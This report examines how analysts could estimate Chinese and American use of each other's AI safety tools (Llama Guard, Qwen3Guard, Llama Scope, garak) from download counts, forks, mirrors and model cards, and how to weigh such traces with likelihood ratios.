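Several Chinese universities and companies run PyPI mirrors, including a well-known one at Tsinghua University. Developers set pip to use a mirror, often because it is faster than PyPI's own site abroad. These mirrors work like the caching mirrors for Hugging Face, except that a full PyPI mirror copies every package in advance, whether or not anyone requests it.

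Suppose a red-teaming tool releases two versions in a month, each with two files, and four full mirrors in China copy every file. PyPI records 16 downloads from China, whether 5,000 developers there then install the tool from those mirrors or nobody does. An analyst can remove many of the mirrors' downloads from the count by excluding those that list bandersnatch, a program for running mirrors, in the installer field, but the 5,000 installs would still be missing.

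Automated tests (CI) inflate PyPI's download counts, as they do Hugging Face's, and the country code for those downloads shows only where the test machines are. The table gives invented examples for one month, excluding downloads made by mirrors.

| Who installs the tool | Downloads recorded for the United States | Downloads recorded for China |
|---|---|---|
| American project that runs 1,000 test jobs | 1,000 | 0 |
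| Chinese company that runs 1,000 test jobs on rented American machines | 1,000 | 0 |
| 50 developers in China who each install once from PyPI | 0 | 50 |
| 5,000 developers in China who use a mirror | 0 | 0 |

The records would show 2,000 American downloads and 50 Chinese ones, although nearly all the people using the tool are in China. Excluding test jobs would remove the 2,000 American downloads if the CI field identified all of those jobs, but it would also remove the only trace of the Chinese company.

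The fields these sources list don't identify users either, so the 50 downloads from China could come from 50 people or from one person's script. Still, steady pip installs from China, excluding tests and mirror software, would be reasonable evidence that someone there uses the tool, though a low number would be very weak evidence that few people do.

Comparing similar packages could reduce the problem with mirrors. Suppose 2 percent of pip installs of ordinary Python testing tools came from China, but 6 percent of installs of an American red-teaming tool did. If developers in China used mirrors equally often for both, the red-teaming tool would have an unusually large Chinese following, though the actual number of users would remain unknown. The comparison would fail if one Chinese company's servers had made most of the tool's installs from China, so the analyst should also check whether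 those installs came in bursts or were spread over many days, software versions and types of computer.

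## What can be concluded about particular safety tools?

Public records identify a few organisations outside China that have worked with Alibaba's guard model, Qwen3Guard, and at least one person who has run Meta's Llama Guard on Chinese chips. They don't show how many developers in China or the United States use the other country's tools. Llama Scope and garak are also worth checking because people get them in different ways. Llama Scope is a collection of sparse autoencoders that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai trained on an American model. garak, from the American chip maker NVIDIA, is red-teaming software that probes language models for weaknesses such as data leaks.

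### The available counts

The guard model figures come from Meta's Hugging Face page for *Llama Guard 4 12B* and the pages that Qwen, Alibaba's model team, keeps there for two sizes of Qwen3Guard. The GitHub figures come from *NVIDIA/garak* (2026) on Trendshift, which tracks popular repositories, and *Open Source LLMs Vulnerability Scanner* on HelloGitHub, a Chinese site that recommends open-source projects. "Blank" means the figure is unknown, not zero.

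| | Llama Guard | Qwen3Guard | Llama Scope | garak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face downloads in a month | 76,428 for Llama Guard 4 (2 May 2026) | 1,334,225 for the 0.6B model (11 June 2026); 11,613 for the 4B model (3 March 2026) | Blank | Does not apply |
| Declared derivatives | 1 quantization of Llama Guard 4 (2 May 2026) | 1 fine-tune and 11 quantizations of the 4B model (3 March 2026) | Blank | Does not apply |
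| ModelScope downloads | Blank | Blank | Blank | Does not apply |
| GitHub stars | About 4,500 for PurpleLlama (16 November 2026) | Blank | Blank | 10,302 (4 December 2026) |
| GitHub forks | 808 for PurpleLlama (16 November 2026) | Blank | Blank | About 1,500 (16 November 2026) |
| PyPI installs | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply | Blank |

Meta keeps Llama Guard's code in the PurpleLlama repository along with other security tools, so some of the repository's stars and forks are unrelated to Llama Guard.

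Hugging Face also distinguishes a missing download count from a count of zero. The page for hxz-sec's *ProbGuard*, a safety classifier, shows a dash and a notice that Hugging Face doesn't track the model's downloads. Llama Scope's main page, OpenMOSS's *Llama-Scope*, has no count because it contains only a description and a small settings file for Git, though it had 26 likes on 27 June 2026. The autoencoders are in other repositories, whose downloads an analyst would have to look up separately.

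The missing ModelScope figures matter most for Llama Guard and Qwen3Guard, because both are available there and many of their Chinese users probably get them from it. The missing figure for NVIDIA's *garak* is the easiest to fill in. Its package page has instructions for installing it from PyPI, and PyPI Stats publishes download totals that exclude known mirrors. PyPI Stats keeps only 180 days of data, so a longer history requires querying PyPI's full records.

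In the first row of the table, the Chinese guard model Qwen3Guard 0.6B has 17 times as many downloads as its American rival, Llama Guard 4. The Qwen model is a twentieth of the size and needs no access request, so it is much easier to load in a test or on a cheap server. The ratio could easily be misread as a general preference for the Chinese guard models, but the 4B version of Qwen3Guard had 11,613 downloads in March, according to Qwen's page, less than a sixth of Llama Guard 4's count two months later.

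### Llama Guard in China

The best evidence of Chinese use is on GitCode, a Chinese code-hosting site. *Llama-Guard-3-8B NPU 适配验证*, by ggg_0963, describes adapting Llama Guard 3 to run on an Ascend 910B2, an AI chip from Huawei. The page lists the exact software versions, gives a command for downloading the weights from a ModelScope copy and includes a test script. Ascend chips are rare outside China, so someone in China has very probably tried an American safety tool. Because the download went through ModelScope, it would not have added to Meta's count on Hugging Face.

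The author may have been testing the chip, though, rather than looking for a guard model. The title translates roughly as "adaptation and verification", and anyone checking which popular models run on Ascend would produce a similar page. The page names no company or laboratory, so it supports only the conclusion that a developer in China probably ran Llama Guard at least once.

Two Chinese organisations also have copies or listings of Llama Guard. The documentation for PaddleNLP, Baidu's language-model toolkit, includes a page called *Llama-Guard-3-8B Files*, which lists four weight files totalling about 15 gigabytes. In 2024, OpenI, a code-hosting site on the domain of Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, had a copy of the folder for Meta's *Llama Guard*. That copy contains instructions and a download script but no weights, and it directs readers to Meta's website to request them. GitHub's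 fork count doesn't include it. Both organisations could have added Llama Guard in a bulk import of Meta's models or code, rather than out of particular interest in it.

Llama Guard is probably used fairly little on Chinese conversations, because Chinese is not among its supported languages. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* lists English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Thai, and Llama Guard 4 supports the same eight. A company with a Chinese chatbot would have to retrain the model or use it in a language Meta doesn't support. This wouldn't be a problem for researchers who run safety tests in English or companies that sell to customers abroad.

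Meta's licence requires anyone who distributes a model trained with Llama Guard 3 to begin the model's name with "Llama". The rule covers retrained versions of Llama Guard 3 and also models trained on its outputs, though the latter would not appear in its model tree. Searching Chinese accounts for guard models with such names could find both kinds, if their makers obeyed the licence.

In May 2026, Llama Guard 4's model tree listed one quantization and no fine-tunes, so there is almost nothing in it to search. Its page also linked to 100 Spaces (browser apps), a round number that may be the most the page can show. Each Space belongs to a named account, so an analyst could check them for Chinese universities or companies. However, developers in China may publish fewer Spaces than others if they can't open Spaces.

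Llama Guard 4's download count can't be used to identify Chinese users. CloudPrice's *Llama Guard 4 12B*, a price comparison page, showed 74,419 monthly downloads in April 2026, close to the figure for May. Regular users would produce such a steady level, but so would scheduled test jobs. CloudPrice also lists three services that sell access to the model for 18 to 20 cents per million tokens, and their customers don't need to download it. Others can use a copy, such as project-free-llama's *Llama-Guard-4-12B*, whose downloads don't count towards Meta's.

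### Qwen3Guard outside China

Qwen3Guard has the clearest foreign users of the four tools. One is Astroware, an AI security start-up, which fine-tuned the 4B version on its own examples and on attacks that people found in Trishool, a contest it runs on the cryptocurrency network Bittensor. It published the result as *Halo4B-guard-alpha*, and the model's page showed 13 downloads in a month. Astroware tested both models on seven public safety tests. The average F1 score, which takes account of both missed harms and false alarms, was 0.858 for the original and 0.865 for the fine-tuned model.

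The gain is small, but the work behind it leaves little doubt that Astroware ran and adapted a Chinese safety tool. Astroware also kept Alibaba's nine categories of harm. One is "politically sensitive topics", which Astroware's and Alibaba's pages both define as the deliberate spread of false information about government actions, historical events or public figures, in the same words. A diplomat who wants to know whether developers in two countries think about risk in similar ways may find the shared categories more interesting than the shared weights.

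It's less clear which country to credit with this use. Astroware describes itself as a Delaware company with a team across Dubai and Bengaluru, so the people who retrained the model may have been in the United Arab Emirates or India rather than the United States. In any case, the use was outside China.

An analyst who relied on the model tree might have missed Astroware. Its card gives the parent's name as Qwen3Guard-4B, but Alibaba's repository is called Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, so Hugging Face may not connect the two. The new model's name doesn't contain "Qwen" either. Alibaba released Qwen3Guard under the Apache 2.0 licence, which has no naming rule like Meta's.

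Mozilla.ai, a company that belongs to the American non-profit Mozilla Foundation, has written code to run Qwen3Guard. Its documentation page *Qwen3Guard* explains how the company's library handles the model's three verdicts. A "safe" message passes, an "unsafe" one fails, and a "controversial" one passes only if the developer turns off strict mode. If the library can't find a verdict in the model's answer, it treats the message as unsafe. Whoever wrote rules this specific very likely ran the model on some examples, but the rules don't show that any of Mozilla.ai's customers chose Qwen3Guard over another option.

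The library loads the 0.6B version unless the developer picks a larger one. Defaults like this can add many downloads from people who never compared the sizes, which may partly explain why the smallest model has by far the most. Another reason could be that Alibaba's Qwen team recommends the generative version of Qwen3Guard for labelling and filtering training data, and for supplying the reward signal in reinforcement learning. A laboratory doing either might load the model on many machines at once. If 1,000 machines each loaded it 45 times a day, they would add 1.35 million downloads in 30 days, slightly more than the model's total for the month to 11 June.

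Some figures suggest that downloads come in bursts. PromptLayer's *Qwen3Guard-Gen-0.6B*, also from June 2026, lists 3.1 million downloads and 73 likes for the model. If the 3.1 million is an all-time total, about 43 percent of it came in a single month, although the model had been out for more than eight months. If it is another 30-day figure, the monthly count more than doubled or more than halved within a few weeks. A few heavy users would explain either pattern better than thousands of small companies would, and those heavy users could be in any country, including China.

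The 11 quantizations are also weak evidence of use. AMAImedia, which develops dubbing software, published *Qwen3 8B Guard Gen NOESIS AWQ INT4* (2026), a quantized copy of the 8B version. The conversion took about an hour, and AMAImedia applied the same recipe to three other Qwen models. According to the model's page, the dubbing system doesn't use the guard model directly, because safety filtering belongs to a later phase. Without that statement, an analyst could reasonably have counted AMAImedia as a company that screens its product with a Chinese safety tool.

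### Llama Scope and the sites that host it

*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) presents 256 sparse autoencoders for Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Base, eight for each of the model's 32 layers. Its first page lists Fudan University, the Shanghai Innovation Institute and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, so Chinese researchers certainly used an American model. However, Llama 3.1 is a general model, not a safety tool. Anyone in the United States who used Llama Scope would be using a Chinese safety tool.

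Neuronpedia, an American interpretability site, hosts Llama Scope, a Chinese set of autoencoders for a Llama model. Its page *4-LLAMASCOPE-RES-32K* covers one of the autoencoders from the model's fourth layer and has 32,768 features to browse, along with instructions for loading the file. The site's developers must have processed the autoencoder to display its features, so they have run a Chinese interpretability tool. Researchers can browse the features on Neuronpedia without downloading anything from Hugging Face.

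The description in OpenMOSS's *Llama Scope* links to Neuronpedia and to an entry in SAELens, a popular library for sparse autoencoders. These links don't establish that American researchers rely on Llama Scope. Neuronpedia hosts many collections, and the Fudan team may have asked for a place on the site. The SAELens entry begins near line 11,000 of a file listing autoencoders that the library can load, so being listed does little to set Llama Scope apart.

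The owner of the account suchitg is a more active user, who uploaded a single autoencoder from the twelfth layer to *llama_scope_lxr_8x*, a repository labelled for SAELens. Someone who picks one file out of 256 probably has an experiment in mind. The account gives no country or employer, so it can't be assigned to either side of the border.

### garak and its Chinese readers

garak's public figures show rapid growth and some attention from Chinese speakers, but they don't identify a single Chinese user. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *NVIDIA/garak* recorded 4,420 stars and 436 forks. Both totals have since more than doubled. HelloGitHub's page presents garak to an audience that reads Chinese, and Trendshift's collection of social media posts includes one in Chinese, from October 2026, that puts garak first among ten repositories for building AI security tools.

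Chinese-language posts may come from Taipei, Singapore or California. This one appeared on X, which China blocks, two days after a Reddit post complained about lists of ten AI security repositories that urge people to save them. Its author may have translated a list that was already going around and never used garak.

Forks of garak have grown proportionally faster than its stars. In May 2025 the project had about one fork for every ten stars, but in the 61 days to 16 November 2026 it gained 233 forks and 769 stars, or about three forks for every ten stars. More developers may be working with the code, or scripts and coding agents may be making more of the forks. NVIDIA merged 45 pull requests in the same period, so at most about a fifth of the new forks could have led to an accepted change by then.

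Two of the forks of NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner* are under personal accounts that name no organisation. One still has an old version of garak's page, from when its developers worked only on Linux and macOS, though the current version also runs on Windows. The fork's owner doesn't seem to have kept it up to date. Two forks are too few to represent the other 1,500 or so. Locating the people who starred garak wouldn't help much either, because only about 3.5 percent of GitHub users give a usable country, according to OSS Insight's *List countries/regions of stargazers*. At that rate, roughly 360 of garak's 10,302 stars would come from users who give one.

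A careless comparison of the two sites could also suggest a surge that never happened. Trendshift listed 1.5k forks for garak on 16 November, and HelloGitHub listed 2k on 4 December. HelloGitHub's figure is rounded to the nearest thousand, so the apparent gain of 500 forks in 18 days is mostly or entirely due to rounding.

### Weighing a trace

A trace is strong evidence of foreign use if it would be much more likely with foreign users than without them. Statisticians call the comparison a likelihood ratio:

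likelihood ratio = (chance of the trace if foreign developers use the tool) / (chance of the trace if they don't)

Multiplying the odds of foreign use by this ratio gives the new odds. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't, so a probability of 20 percent is odds of 1 to 4, or 0.25.

In a hypothetical example, the official in Washington thinks, before looking at any data, that there is a 20 percent chance that at least one organisation in China has run or adapted an American guard model. The table shows how each of three traces, taken alone, would change that estimate. All the numbers are invented.

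| Trace | Chance if an organisation in China uses the tool | Chance if none does | Likelihood ratio | New probability of use in China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One million downloads in a month | 30% | 25% | 1.2 | 23% |
| An exact copy on a Chinese model site | 40% | 20% | 2 | 33% |
| A retrained version from a named Chinese laboratory | 5% | 0.05% | 100 | 96% |

The million downloads barely change the estimate, because test jobs and servers in other countries could easily produce them, and users in China might add very little to the total.

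The retrained version is unlikely to appear even if organisations in China use the tool, because most would keep such work private. If none of them used it, the trace could appear only through error or deception, such as a wrong parent on the model card or an account that falsely claims to be the laboratory's. That is far less likely, so finding the retrained version raises the odds that organisations in China use the tool from 0.25 to 25.

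This result depends on how sure the official is that the trace is genuine. If the chance of such a mistake or deception were 1 percent instead of 0.05 percent, the ratio would be 5 and the new probability only 56 percent. Checking whether the laboratory's own website links to the account would therefore be more useful than collecting more download figures.

The ratios can be multiplied only if the traces are independent. Two independent exact copies on Chinese sites would give a combined ratio of 4 and a probability of 50 percent. The probability should stay at 33 percent if one site automatically copied the other, because the second copy would then add no evidence. Baidu's file list and the ModelScope copy of Llama Guard 3 could be related in this way.

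The strength of the evidence also depends on the question. The GitCode page makes it almost certain that someone in China has tried Llama Guard, but it is poor evidence that many companies there rely on it, since one engineer could have written it even if no one else was interested.

### When a search finds nothing

Finding no traces of a tool's use is usually weak evidence that nobody uses it, and sometimes it is hardly evidence at all. Suppose that 20 of garak's 1,500 forks belonged to Chinese companies. Two forks picked at random would still include none of those 20 about 97 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent if no Chinese company had a fork. The likelihood ratio is 0.97, so finding no Chinese company in two forks should barely change anyone's estimate of whether Chinese companies have forked garak.

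A complete search is more informative, but how much more depends on how many users there might be. In the next table, each Chinese company that uses a tool has a 3 percent chance of leaving a public trace. The official starts with a 50 percent probability that the stated number of companies use the tool and a 50 percent probability that none do. These numbers are also invented.

| Possible number of companies using the tool | Chance that none leaves a trace | Probability of use after an empty search |
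|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 49% |
| 10 | 74% | 42% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% |

Finding nothing in a search would therefore be fairly good evidence against use by 100 companies, but not against use by ten. Even the figure in the last row depends on each company deciding separately whether to publish anything. If all the companies stayed quiet for the same reason, such as fear of losing access to American software, the search would find nothing however many there were.

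The chance that using a tool leaves a public trace also differs between countries and tools. Astroware had little reason to hide that it had retrained Qwen3Guard, and a published model helps a start-up attract customers. A Chinese bank that screened messages with Llama Guard would have no model to advertise. If analysts found three foreign users of Qwen3Guard and none of Llama Guard, this difference in publicity could explain the entire gap.

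### Confirming a lead

A technical report is usually the best confirmation, if it explains what the developer did with the tool. If a company reported filtering its training data with Qwen3Guard, that would show it relied on the model, whereas including Qwen3Guard only in a table of test results would show that the company had tried it, perhaps only briefly.

The next evidence to look for is code that imports the tool. This code is most convincing when it handles details particular to that tool, as Mozilla.ai's code does with the "controversial" verdict, and when it is part of a product rather than just a list of supported models. Settings that switch the tool on by default would be stronger evidence still. Public code may not show whether anyone runs the part that uses the tool.

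Developers can also say which tools they use. AMAImedia's remark about its dubbing software shows that such a statement can be valuable even when a developer says it does not use a tool. Companies sometimes exaggerate, so a statement is more reliable when the company names the version, describes what the tool does for it, and would be embarrassed if the statement were false.

Several of these sources together show how Astroware's guard models were developed and used. The card for its first guard model lists Qwen3Guard-4B as the base and gives test results for both models. A later card, Astroware's *HaloGuard 1.0-4B*, confirms that the earlier model had that base. TAO Daily's *Chutes Adopts Trishool’s Halo Guard in a Major Bittensor Product Deployment* reports that another Bittensor project, Chutes, is putting Halo Guard Alpha into two products, Chutes Chat and Fictio, to protect live conversations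 from attacks.

If that is the same model, as the name suggests, a descendant of Alibaba's safety tool has screened messages for a foreign company's customers, although its page showed only 13 downloads in a month. The link to Chutes is the weakest part because it rests on TAO Daily, a trade publication about Bittensor. A statement or code from Chutes would be better evidence. Such a finding can also go out of date quickly. According to the later card, Astroware built its newer model on Qwen3.5, a general model, instead of Qwen3Guard. The company still depends on Chinese weights, but it has replaced the Chinese safety tool with its own.
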